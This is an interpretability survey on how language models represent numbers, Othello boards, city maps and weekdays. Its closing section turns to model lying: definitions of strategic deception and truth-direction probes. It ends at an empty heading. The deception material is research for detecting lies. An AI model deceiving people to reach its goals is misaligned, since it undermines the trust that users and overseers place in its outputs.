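In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) compared activations for the numbers 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and order. The activations for different tasks mostly varied along different directions, but the arrangement of the numbers stayed similar. After the researchers aligned the arrangements with the best rotation, shift and uniform scaling, the average mismatch between tasks was about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the numbers.

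Sentences about odd, even and prime numbers produced different arrangements, and Hu and colleagues left them out of that comparison. In Qwen2.5-Math, the direction that separates odd from even was at 88.8 degrees to the direction for magnitude. The angle for prime numbers was 68.8 degrees. We would expect this difference because, from 1 to 9, the odd and even numbers both average 5, while the primes average 4.25 and the composite numbers 6.75. Nine numbers are also too few to reveal much about logarithmic spacing, and no two of them share a last digit, so they can't show whether the model places numbers with the same last digit closer together.

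The helix is more useful for some tasks than others. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* replaced GPT-J's activation for a number with the closest point on the fitted helix, and measured how far this restored the right answer. The helix worked better than a PCA approximation with the same number of dimensions for addition and for subtracting 23. It worked worse for multiplying by 1.5, dividing by 5 and solving x − a = 0, so the model probably uses other structure for these tasks.

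*Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (Bassi and Tomar, 2026) examines numbers in ordinary web text, where they can be years, prices or page numbers. The paper groups the numbers by order of magnitude and compares the centroids of the groups' representations in three models. Capturing 90% of the variation among the centroids takes four or five directions, and plots show no clear order, whereas studies that used fixed prompts found a logarithmic line. Linear probes still recover some of the magnitude, with R² values of 0.54 to 0.69 in the best layers.

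For the column of a table or the depth of nested brackets, one direction captured more than 90% of the variation. The values may still be unevenly spaced, because a single outlier can account for most of the variation. In Gemma-2-2B, the centroid for depth 0 was far from the others, while those for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction.

### Scoring rival distances on the same activations

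These studies use different numbers, prompts and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues developed a method that scores several proposed distances on the same activations (*Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, 2025).

The researcher first chooses a distance d between the labels, such as the difference between two dates. Ordinary multidimensional scaling turns the table of distances into ideal positions. It does this by squaring the distances, subtracting the row and column averages, and multiplying by −½, which gives a table of inner products. The largest eigenmodes of this table supply the coordinates. A linear map W is then fitted from the activations x to these positions, with a penalty on large weights. Finally, the method checks the distances on data left out of the fitting:

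S = Σ(‖Wx_i − Wx_j‖ − d_ij)² / Σd_ij².

This score, called stress, is 0 when all the distances match and 1 when W maps every item to the same point. Repeating the procedure with a line, a logarithmic line, a circle or separate clusters shows which hypothesis fits best.

Tiblias and colleagues applied the method mainly to time. They used prompts that listed the dates on which three people did something, then asked a question about them. The dates, as represented at the end of the prompt, formed a circle when the question was who did it first and clusters when the question was who did it in spring. For cities, a sphere fitted slightly better than a flat map, which supports the idea that models represent longitude as a loop. Adding noise along the directions the method found reduced accuracy, while adding the same noise along small random sets of directions had no detectable effect.

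The scores for different shapes were often close together, so the researchers had to repeat the analysis many times to identify the best fit. Durations fitted a logarithmic line best, but the durations in the prompts were spaced roughly logarithmically. Like any linear probe, W can distort distances, so low stress is weak evidence about the raw distances between activations.

The method could be used to compare all four distances between numbers, though nobody has yet done so. The test should include all the numbers from 0 to 999, so that the distances lead to different predictions, and should hold some numbers out of the fitting entirely, not just some of the prompts that contain them. It would also need more than the three dimensions that Tiblias and colleagues used. Placing ten digits at equal distances from one another takes nine dimensions, so treating all changes of digit equally in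 three-digit numbers takes nine for each digit, or 27. With only three dimensions, the digit hypothesis would fit badly even if it were correct.

If several representations coexist, more than one distance should score well. Researchers could estimate how much each contributes by using all four candidate distances together to predict the squared distances between the raw activations, much as Marjieh and colleagues did with similarity ratings. Repeating this for each layer and prompt would show whether the mixture changes when a model goes from reading a number to calculating with it.

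## Whether networks trained on moves reconstruct the board or the city

Games and street grids are much less ambiguous than numbers. Every square on a board has a fixed row and column, and the rules determine the exact position after every move. Researchers can train a network only on lists of moves, so they know exactly what information it received.

### Othello from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, along a row, column or diagonal. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, so working out the position means following every capture.

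In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Each move is a token that names one of the 60 squares that are empty at the start, such as C4. The tokens began with random embeddings, so nothing in the input indicated that C4 is next to B4, or that there is a board at all. After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorization can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% for a network whose training data left out all games that began with one of the four possible opening moves.

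Li and colleagues then trained a probe for each square to predict whether it was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the roughly 27% for probes trained on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time in the best layer, so the researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes had done poorly because of how the discs were labelled. When they labelled each disc "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "theirs" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white, the probes' accuracy rose from 75% to as high as 99.6%. If one direction in the activations separates "mine" from "theirs", a black disc is at one end of it when black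 is about to move and at the other end when white is. To recover the colour, a probe has to reverse its reading every turn. A nonlinear probe can do this, but a linear probe can't because it only computes a weighted sum of the activations.

Both studies also changed the network's activations so that a probe read one square differently, then compared the predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Without an edit, the predictions contained an average of 2.7 errors. After Nanda and colleagues added the direction for the square's new label, the average was 0.1. The encoding of the board therefore affects the network's moves. Other information may affect them too, because from about the middle of the game onwards the correct moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the complete board.

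### What the moves reveal without any captures

A move list already reveals part of the board, since a played square is never empty again. To measure how much, Garg calculated a floor from simple features, such as who had played each square and how long ago, without simulating any captures. The ceiling here is 1, because the moves fully determine the board.

| Labels | Floor without captures | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
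|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

The linear probe for black and white does worse than a predictor that ignores captures, so its score is not evidence that the network tracks captures. Adding the activations to a linear predictor that already had the simple features lowered its accuracy by 0.001. With the relative labels, adding the activations raised accuracy by 0.18, and the linear probe recovered 92% of the gap between floor and ceiling. This is strong evidence that the network computes captures and encodes the result linearly.

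The nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45% of the gap, but Garg trained it on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original work. The 98% accuracy that Li and colleagues reported would correspond to about 90% of the gap.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) tested whether the network has a second encoding of the board. After the researchers removed the directions that a linear probe used for each square, a newly trained probe was right only 33% of the time. They treated this as chance accuracy for three labels and concluded that the linear encoding is unique. But a probe that always predicted "empty" would be right about half the time, so the 33% is hard to interpret without knowing how they averaged it.

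### Whether neighbouring squares have similar encodings

A network could pass all these tests without its encodings reflecting the layout of the board. Each square has its own probe, so the probes would work equally well if the directions for A1 and A2 were no more alike than those for A1 and H8. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) also notes that Othello-GPT's directions could have been scattered at random, with the network tracking spatial relationships by some other means.

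Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, likewise argue that probes don't reveal how the information is arranged as a whole. They trained seven kinds of language model on Othello and compared the embedding of the most likely next move with those of other squares. In the positions they illustrate from their two best models, the closest embedding belongs to an adjacent square. They don't report how often this happens.

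Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, measured the arrangement with a new kind of probe. An ordinary set of linear probes has 192 unrelated directions, one for each combination of 64 squares and three labels. The new probe instead learns one list of numbers r_s for each square s and one list f_c for each label c (mine, theirs or empty). It also learns a linear map that turns an activation into a table B. The score for label c on square s is

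r_sᵀ B f_c,

and the probe chooses the label with the highest score. Every label uses the same list for a given square, which separates the squares from what is on them and makes it possible to compare one square with another.

Lee and colleagues used 52 numbers for each square and two for each label. With 64 numbers, each square could have its own axis, and the probe would only be the 192 directions in another form. The smaller probe reached 99% accuracy with 42% fewer parameters than the ordinary probes. A general-purpose compression of the ordinary probes to the same size reached only 85%, so the split into squares and labels captures something that general-purpose compression misses. Editing the board through the smaller probe also reduced errors in the predicted moves to nearly zero, even when the researchers changed several squares at once.

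They then tested the lists for the squares in two ways. For each square, they found the squares whose lists were closest to its own, taking as many as it has neighbours on the board (eight in the middle, five at an edge and three in a corner). About 60% of these were true neighbours, compared with about 10% for squares picked at random. Most of the rest were on the same row, column or diagonal as the original square.

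The second test covered all 2,016 pairs of squares. Lee and colleagues grouped the pairs by how many rows and columns apart the two squares were, then predicted each pair's cosine similarity from its group's average. These predictions explained 54% of the variance.

They repeated the analysis on two baselines. In one, they trained the probe on boards with each square's content chosen independently at random, and row and column gaps explained only 3% of the variance. That is about what chance would produce, because averages over 63 groups explain about 3% of the variance among 2,016 unrelated numbers. The form of the probe therefore doesn't produce the board's distance structure by itself.

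The other baseline used realistic positions but no network. Each combination of square and label got a random list of 512 numbers, and the researchers represented each position by the sum of its 64 lists. The lists contain no information about which squares are adjacent, yet the gaps still explained 0.24 of the variance, probably because nearby squares tend to have related contents. A probe with only 52 numbers for 64 squares has to let some squares overlap, and overlap does the least harm between squares whose contents are correlated. Prieto and colleagues found the same effect in networks that had to compress word statistics, but here it arises in the probe.

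A probe can find a partial map of the board even in codes that have none, as the 0.24 baseline shows. Without this baseline, the whole 0.54 would have seemed to come from Othello-GPT. The difference between the scores is good evidence that the network's activations contribute board structure of their own, but it does not explain where that structure comes from. It may come from the games the network learned from, in which nearby squares have related contents. Similarity along rows, columns and diagonals could also help the network calculate legal moves, since captures run along these lines.

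The 0.54 figure also does not measure how closely the distances match the board. The test allows each combination of gaps to have any average similarity, so it would give a high score to an arrangement in which squares four columns apart were consistently more alike than adjacent ones. The neighbour test rules out this case, but neither test checks whether the distances are proportional to those on the board.

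Which squares look similar also depends partly on the probe. As with queries and keys in attention, the square lists can be distorted without altering any score if B changes to match. The baselines partly control for this, since they use the same kind of probe. A more direct test would compare the directions in activation space that the probe implies for different squares, because these stay the same when the lists and B change together. Lee and colleagues calculated these directions and found that they closely matched the ordinary linear probes, but their two geometry tests used the square lists.

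The researchers do not claim that Othello-GPT multiplies squares by labels as their probe does, or that it has separate parts for squares and labels. They also leave open how the structure relates to the network's mechanisms. The edits show that the network uses the contents of the squares, but nobody has changed the distances between squares to see whether its moves get worse.

### Distances from one move to the next

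Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, measured a different distance in Othello-GPT, between its activations at successive moves. If legal play changes the activations by a typical amount at each stage of the game, an illegal move might disturb this pattern. They compared the length of each step with the average length of that step over 2,000 legal games. Their detector scores a move highly if the steps from that move onwards are shorter, relative to this average, than the four steps before it.

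An illegal move scored higher than a legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was about 76% for moves to an empty square that trapped nothing, but only 60% for moves to an occupied square. Applying the same method to the output of a sparse autoencoder raised the overall figure to about 75%. The scores for legal and illegal moves still overlapped heavily, and the detector can't classify a move without the three that follow it. Linear probes trained on labelled examples separated legal from illegal moves accurately, so the activations contain much more information about legality than step length does.

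### A street map that came out wrong

Predicting legal moves can be a poor test of whether a network has learned its domain. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a game in which players drop discs into seven columns that each hold 1,000. A model that ignores the board and picks a column at random makes a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are almost never full.

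Two stricter tests use longer sequences and rely only on the model's outputs. If two sequences lead to the same state, the model should accept the same continuations after both. If they lead to different states and a continuation is legal from only one of them, the model should accept it only after the sequence that leads to that state.

Their main example was Manhattan, represented as 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 one-way links. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides and trained transformers to predict the next direction, such as north-east, from the start, the destination and the directions so far. Some transformers learned from shortest routes, some from shortest routes with random changes to the street lengths, and some from random walks.

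The networks almost always gave a direction that was possible at the current intersection, and a probe suggested that they encoded the taxi's location. But they did badly on the stricter tests. The street map that Vafa and colleagues reconstructed from the generated routes contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets. The networks also often failed when forced to take detours. Vafa and colleagues concluded that the networks were far from recovering the real map.

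Othello networks differed in a similar way. As Cao and colleagues summarise the results, a version trained on championship games accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. When a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, most of the games it produced were invalid. The version trained on random play did not have these problems. Expert players visit only a narrow range of positions, so predicting their moves depends less on knowing the general rules.

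### An accurate map inside the same network

*World Modeling in Transformers* used activations from the Manhattan network trained on random walks to fit a linear probe that predicts an intersection's latitude and longitude from its activation centroid. The probe was fit on 80% of the intersections and reached an R² of 0.988 for both coordinates on the rest.

The same probe on an untrained network reached 0.534 for latitude and 0.474 for longitude. The untrained network probably scored this high because routes through neighbouring intersections often share a start or a destination, so even random activations would have similar averages there. Measured from these baseline scores, the trained network closed about 97% of the remaining gap, so the map is mostly a result of training.

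However, the distances between centroids depend more on which directions a taxi can take than on where it is. Clusters of centroids matched groups of intersections with the same legal moves at 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, but matched geographical clusters at only 0.19. Among pairs with the same legal moves, location still had some effect. The closest fifth on the map had an average cosine similarity of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for the farthest fifth. An auditor who expected distances between activations to follow distances in the city would be wrong about most pairs, even though a linear probe can recover an almost perfect map.

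This arrangement helps to explain the mistakes. The network has more than 4,500 intersections to represent, but 90% of the variation among their centroids lies in 244 dimensions, so their representations overlap. The signal for the taxi's true position is normally the strongest, but when it weakens, the signal for another intersection can exceed it. The network then favours moves that are legal at that other intersection. This does no immediate harm if the two intersections have the same legal moves, but otherwise the taxi may take a street that doesn't exist.

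The routes used to reconstruct the map made such slips more likely because their start and destination were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. More than half of the failures happened after at least 60 moves with at least 20 still to go, a situation that made up only 0.1% of the training data. Even so, the taxi's position could be decoded with 99% accuracy, and only 8.5% of rides included an illegal move. But each illegal move adds a false street to the reconstruction, so occasional errors over thousands of rides produce a tangled map.

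Failures on the stricter test, which compares two routes to the same place, have a similar explanation. The researchers inspected 146 pairs of routes, 94 of which failed the test. In every pair, they could decode the correct intersection from the network's activations after either route. The network had located the taxi correctly at that point and made its error later.

To test this explanation, the researchers strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success with detours rose from 63% to 72%. The weak signal therefore caused some of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detours still failed.

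The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Vafa and colleagues define recovering the world as accepting exactly the routes that the real streets allow, and by that definition the network fails, however good its internal map is. Their conclusion is also better supported for the networks trained on shortest routes, where only 13% to 17% of intersections could be identified at least 90% of the time, compared with 99.6% in the network trained on random walks.

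### Which parts of the map the network uses

The researchers tested whether the network uses its encoding of the current intersection by editing the activations. They subtracted the centroid direction for the true intersection and added the one for another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of cases, the network then chose the move that would reach the destination from the substituted intersection. With directions for random intersections, this happened 8% of the time.

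They also found a circle that encodes the direction from the taxi to its destination. Setting the encoded direction to a chosen bearing made the taxi travel that way, with a median error of 18 degrees. When they removed the circle, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of rides that reached a distant destination fell from 94% to 23%.

These experiments show that the network uses the identity of the current intersection and the direction of the destination. As the paper acknowledges, they don't show that it uses the layout of latitude and longitude the probe recovered. The network could calculate the direction of the destination from the two sets of coordinates, but it could also have separately learned which way to go for many pairs of places. Distorting the coordinates while leaving each intersection identifiable would help distinguish these two possibilities.

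## Whether the points between known values mean anything

A curve through the seven weekday centroids also passes through points between them, such as an activation halfway between Monday and Tuesday that perhaps no sentence has ever produced. If that activation represents something between the two days to the network, such as Monday night or doubt about which day it is, the length of the curve is meaningful. Otherwise the curve is only a researcher's way of joining seven points, and another smooth curve through them could have a different length. Only the straight-line distances between centroids would then be left to compare with the calendar.

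Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, set two conditions for calling such a curve continuous. Activations between the known values have to occur naturally, and they have to affect later computation as an in-between value would. Gupta and colleagues tested the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B and concluded that it behaves more like seven separate states. This seems to conflict with the smooth transitions that Wurgaft and colleagues found when they steered the same model.

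### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues averaged the model's outputs as well as its activations. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for everything else. They measured how far apart two outputs p and q are with the Hellinger distance, which is the ordinary distance between the square roots of the probabilities, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

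d(p, q) = ‖√p − √q‖ / √2.

Taking square roots gives small probabilities more weight, since 0.01 becomes 0.1. This matters because the model usually puts most of its probability on one day. The loop in the outputs comes from the small remainder, which goes mostly to neighbouring days.

They then fitted a smooth curve exactly through the centroids in each space. The table shows how well two kinds of distance between activations correlate with distance along the output curve. The last two columns show how far the outputs strayed from that curve during steering (lower is better).

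| Concept | Correlation, along the curve | Correlation, straight line | Straying, steering along the curve | Straying, steering in a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The correlations can't show whether the points between centroids mean anything. For weekdays, Wurgaft and colleagues added four points between every pair of centroids, so 84 of the 91 points they compared lie between days. But they calculated these points from the two fitted curves, without running the model on them. They added no points for ages, so the age correlation covers only whole years.

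Steering does run the model on in-between activations, and following the curve worked much better than following a straight line for all four concepts. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* reports that on the straight path between weekdays, some of the predicted tokens weren't days. However, the researchers changed only 64 directions of the activation when they followed the curve, while on the straight line they replaced the whole activation with a point between two averages. Some of the curve's advantage may therefore come from preserving the rest of what the prompt had produced.

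Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a series of outputs along the output curve and searched for activations that would produce them. The search started from a straight line but found a path closer to the activation curve. This path matched the curve with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.42 and 0.24 for the straight line. So at this layer, smooth transitions in the output seem to require activations near the curve. But a smooth transition from Monday to Tuesday may only be a changing mixture of the two answers, which doesn't require a value between them.

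### Steering early and steering late

Wurgaft and colleagues steered at layer 28 of 32, at the position where the model is about to answer. Gupta and colleagues steered at layer 2, at the weekday itself, in 140 sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation around the ring in equal steps and measured the effect at the full stop. The output barely changed near each day but changed quickly between days, and this difference grew from layer to layer.

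The two results are compatible, because Gupta and colleagues reproduced both on Wurgaft and colleagues' questions. Steering the starting day at layer 2 produced a stepwise change, and steering the answer at layer 28 produced a smooth one. They explain that a late change passes almost directly into the output, while later layers can amplify or suppress an early change.

Suppose that moving from Monday to Tuesday steadily lowers the log-odds of Monday over Tuesday from 4 to −4. Monday's probability then falls from 90% to 10% over about 55% of the path, which looks smooth. If later layers multiply the log-odds by five, the same fall takes only 11% of the path, which looks like a step. A smooth response near the output is therefore weak evidence that the model represents the week as continuous.

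The layers also differ in what they represent. In the arithmetic questions, the activation at layer 2 represents the starting day and the one at layer 28 represents the answer. Feucht and colleagues found that the same model does the sum between these layers, using numbers rather than a weekly circle. A starting point between Monday and Tuesday would probably have to become one number or the other before the model could add to it. But the arithmetic can't fully explain the steps, because they also appeared in sentences that require no arithmetic.

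### Sensitivity as a sign of natural activations

Gupta and colleagues also used sensitivity to small changes to judge which points on the ring are natural. This method builds on earlier evidence that small changes to an activation often have almost no effect. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports regions of activation space where the output hardly changes, separated by boundaries where it changes sharply. The regions became more distinct with training and in larger models. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that activations the model itself produced were more robust to small changes than random or artificially assembled ones.

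If naturally occurring activations are robust to small changes, a continuous ring of them should be about equally robust all the way round. Gupta and colleagues measured how much small changes at layer 2 affected layer 28, starting from points on, inside and outside the ring. Sensitivity was lowest at the seven days, and the regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards from each day like spokes.

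The size of the effect depends on the direction of the change. The table shows the models' sensitivity at points between days divided by their sensitivity at the days.

| Model | Changes around the ring | Changes in all directions together |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.71 | 1.12 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.68 | 1.30 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.34 | 1.01 |

The first column is good evidence that Llama and Mistral sort activations into days, because a small movement around the ring matters most near the border between two days. In the second column, which bears more directly on whether activations between days are unnatural, the difference is only 12% in Llama and almost none in GPT-2 XL.

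Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows what causes the stable regions, or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) notes that the stable regions are more pronounced when more layers separate the change from the measurement. A test from layer 2 to layer 28 might therefore produce steps for many concepts, including continuous ones.

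The steps might also arise because there are only seven day names to predict. When Gupta and colleagues excluded these names from the output, the effect shrank, but seven peaks remained. The most regular peaks came from tokens unrelated to weekdays.

### Looking for something in the gaps

Points between two days would most naturally represent times of day. Engels and colleagues found that phrases such as "early morning" shift a weekday's activation towards the day before, and later times shift it towards the day after. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in sentences such as "It was 9 pm on Monday", but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. If the ring encoded the hour evenly, with each day's centroid at noon, times near midnight would be about 26 degrees from that centroid. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts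 of about the same size.

The model does represent the hour, but almost entirely outside the plane of the weekday circle, where 99.8% of the variation between hours lay in these sentences. Gupta and colleagues then used unfinished sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" to test which directions affect the predicted time. Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it equally far along the direction that separates late times from early ones, with the part along the ring removed, made the prediction 1.1 hours later or 1.8 hours earlier. This result is the strongest evidence against a continuous ring because it doesn't depend on what sensitivity means.

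The second candidate is uncertainty. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", varying the two days and how strongly the wording favoured one of them. As the wording became more balanced, activations moved towards the centre of the ring, ending 21% to 27% closer to it, but stayed about as near to one day's spoke. When the wording favoured the other day, most activations were on that day's spoke instead.

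A simple mixture of two days doesn't explain this either. An even mixture of Monday and Wednesday would lie halfway along the straight line between them, inside the ring and in the direction of Tuesday. But for days two apart, the activations were on average only about 0.2 days from the nearest spoke, so they seem to be closer to one day even when the sentence doesn't indicate one.

The evidence is weakest for neighbouring days, where it matters most. Uncertainty between Monday and Tuesday could plausibly lie on the arc that joins them, whereas nobody would expect uncertainty between Monday and Wednesday to look like Tuesday. For neighbouring days, Gupta and colleagues found that the two groups of activations were too close together to separate cleanly.

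Wurgaft and colleagues' results also suggest that uncertainty lies off the ring. They asked the larger Llama 3.1 70B to count up to 20 days ahead, which made its answers less certain. When they grouped the questions by the number of days, the centroids formed circles stacked roughly into a cylinder. The day changed around each circle, and the model's uncertainty changed from one circle to the next.

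### What ordinary text puts between the days

Gupta and colleagues also looked for in-between activations without guessing what they might represent. They collected 49,678 excerpts of web text, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday, and recorded the activation at that weekday. At first the gaps between days seemed to contain activations, because those for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 times the ring's radius and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart.

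To find out what caused the scatter, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, giving seven activations per excerpt. The preceding text mostly shifted all seven together, keeping the circle's arrangement and orientation. After they subtracted the average of each set of seven, the scatter fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared.

Subtracting the average would not have hidden a rotation of the circle, in which every day moves part of the way towards the next, so the result is good evidence that ordinary text rarely causes one. But the subtraction would remove a shift of all seven activations towards Monday, for example in text that strongly suggests Monday. The subtraction was also done by the researchers, whereas the next layer receives the original activation. Natural activations do occur in the plane between the days, but the experiment shows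 that their positions mostly reflect the surrounding text rather than values between two days.

The excerpts also leave out the most likely source of such values. People usually write the time after the day, as in "Monday evening", and a language model processes text from left to right, so it processes "Monday" before "evening". The combined meaning could only appear at a later position, where the weekday circle shrinks to about a tenth of its size.

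### Separate words and continuous quantities

On this evidence, the weekday circle in Llama 3.1 8B is best understood as seven separate states in calendar order. The model doesn't represent a stretch of time along the arc between two days, so the arc's length doesn't measure one. We can't conclude the same about every curve in this field, because weekdays are especially likely to be represented as separate states. Each has its own word, and almost nothing people write requires a value between two of them.

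*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) similarly distinguishes text from images. Words are separate items, so no meaningful path connects one token's embedding to another's, whereas images can change smoothly. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025), however, reports that language models treat an embedding between two tokens as meaning something different from either. Both can be true, because a model may respond sensibly to an input it never receives in practice, which would meet the second of Gupta and colleagues' conditions but not the first.

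Release dates are a better example of a continuous concept. Modell fitted a curve to the dates of 29,503 songs, films and books in Llama 2 7B, with dates recorded as fractions of a year. He steered activations towards each year from 1950 to 2019 and measured the probability the model gave to years within two of the target. The effect peaked at layer 8 or layer 14, depending on the decade of the work, fell sharply after layer 15 and was gone by layer 20. The model's answers tended to follow the target year.

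Steering along a curve can therefore produce graded changes well before the output. But works exist from every year, so this curve has no large gaps between known values. A margin of two years would also hide jumps between consecutive years. Larger jumps could exist too, because the activations roughly separate the decades and Modell did not test whether equal movements along the curve changed the answer by equal amounts.

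The simulated car in a valley should be the clearest case, since it can be anywhere on the slope. Wurgaft and colleagues report that distances along the activation and output curves correlated at 0.99, compared with 0.06 for straight-line distances. However, they calculated the "output" from the distances between an activation and the average activations for different positions, rather than using the network's predicted picture, so the test largely compares the activations with themselves. The predicted pictures are better evidence. On the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill, while on the straight path it became blurred and then jumped to its destination.

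### Tests that could decide the question

One way to test the points between known values is to withhold a known value and check whether the curve predicts it. Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues (2026) did something close to this in *MAxBench*. They sampled random points along a weekday curve and blended them into models' activations while the models followed unrelated instructions. A second language model scored the answers from 0 to 2 on whether they mentioned days, covered all of them, were fluent and followed the instruction.

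Fitting the curve without some of the days lowered the combined score only slightly, from 1.93 to 1.84 in Gemma-3-27B and from 1.71 to 1.69 in Llama 3.1 8B. But the score is too coarse to show whether the curve fills the gaps correctly. If two days never appeared and everything else were perfect, it would fall only from 2 to about 1.9. In Llama, sampling from a flat region around the average of the days that were not withheld even scored slightly higher than either curve.

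A better test would leave a value out when fitting the curve, then compare the curve's prediction with the model's actual activation for that value. With ages, for example, researchers could fit a curve through the activations for whole years and check whether "six and a half" falls halfway between six and seven. They could then steer the activation along the curve from six to seven in an early layer and ask the model about something that changes smoothly with age, such as a child's height. If distance along the curve means something, steering halfway should have about the same effect as writing "six and a half". A sudden jump in the answers would favour the view that the model represents six and seven as separate states. Height is a better question than age here because the model usually gives ages in whole numbers.

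Gupta and colleagues suggest colour for future work. Savietto and colleagues' images already cover 100 hues, so researchers could leave out the hues between green and blue, fit a curve through the rest, and check whether the missing hues fall on it at the right distances. Researchers should also test a gap within green. Human judgements change at the boundaries between colour names, so a jump between green and blue wouldn't by itself rule out a continuous representation.

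For physical position, researchers could fit the curve without part of the slope, steer through the gap, and measure where the car appears in the predicted picture. Equal distances along the curve should move the car equal distances along the slope. Researchers could also use the car to check the sensitivity method, since every position on the slope occurs naturally. If sensitivity still dipped at whichever positions they had used to fit the curve, the dips around the seven weekdays would be much weaker evidence that the gaps between them are unnatural.

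## What lying changes inside a model

Researchers can get the correct distances between dates or places from a calendar or an atlas before they look inside a network. They have no such reference for lying, and even the term needs a careful definition. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) defines a lie as an assertion the model believes to be false, and a model's belief as what it consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie. This requires only that the output contradict what the model otherwise treats as true, not that the model have anything like human beliefs.

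This definition excludes honest errors, in which the model has no correct answer to contradict. Other cases are less clear. A model that gives a wrong answer because the user asked for one misleads nobody, and when a model plays a spy who denies a break-in, the falsehood belongs to the character. Many studies of lying rely on such instructed or acted falsehoods because they are easy to produce. The main safety concern is the narrower case that *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) calls strategic deception, which means systematically trying to give someone a false belief to achieve something.

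### A direction for truth

Much of this research builds on *The Geometry of Truth*, in which Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied true and false statements but not lying. They gave Llama-2 models short statements about cities, translations and the sizes of numbers, and recorded the activation at the end of each statement. In the 13- and 70-billion-parameter models, true and false statements on the same topic formed separate groups along the main directions of variation. In the 13-billion model, statements that one number is larger than another separated in the opposite direction to statements that it is smaller, but in the 70-billion model both separated in the same direction.

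They obtained a truth direction by subtracting the mean activation for false statements from the mean for true ones. They added this direction to the activations for false statements about Spanish words and measured how far the model's preference for "TRUE" over "FALSE" moved towards its usual level for true statements. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction learned from statements about cities and their negations closed 85% of the gap. Subtracting it from the activations for true statements closed 97% of the gap the other way. A direction from logistic regression, a standard way to train a probe, classified the statements about as accurately but closed only 33% and 52% of the gap.

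True statements are often more plausible as text than false ones, but negation can reverse this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the most probable country for the 70-billion-parameter model is France, which would make the sentence false. On some datasets of negated statements, probes trained to separate likely from unlikely text did worse than chance at separating true from false statements, so the truth direction reflects more than plausibility. It could still represent something like "widely believed", since the main datasets all contain uncontroversial facts.

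Garg tested how well wording alone predicts whether a statement is true, using a baseline trained on short sequences of characters and words. The baseline reaches 97% to 99% accuracy on number comparisons, so a probe's high accuracy there is almost no evidence of a truth direction. But wording learned from one dataset doesn't help with another. When trained on number comparisons and tested on translations, the baseline scored 49%, which is chance, and the model's probes scored 97%. When trained on statements about cities and tested on negated translations, the baseline scored 50% and the probes 96% to 99%. The evidence for a truth direction comes from the probes' transfer between topics.

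A truth direction is still very different from a circle of months. Truth has two values in these datasets, so there is only one domain distance, and any two distinct centroids match it up to a constant factor. A scaled isometry is therefore guaranteed and uninformative. Researchers also can't predict from the concept of truth which direction will separate the groups or how far apart they will be. They have to learn both from labelled examples, and the same is true of signatures of lying.

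### Lies that a truth probe misses

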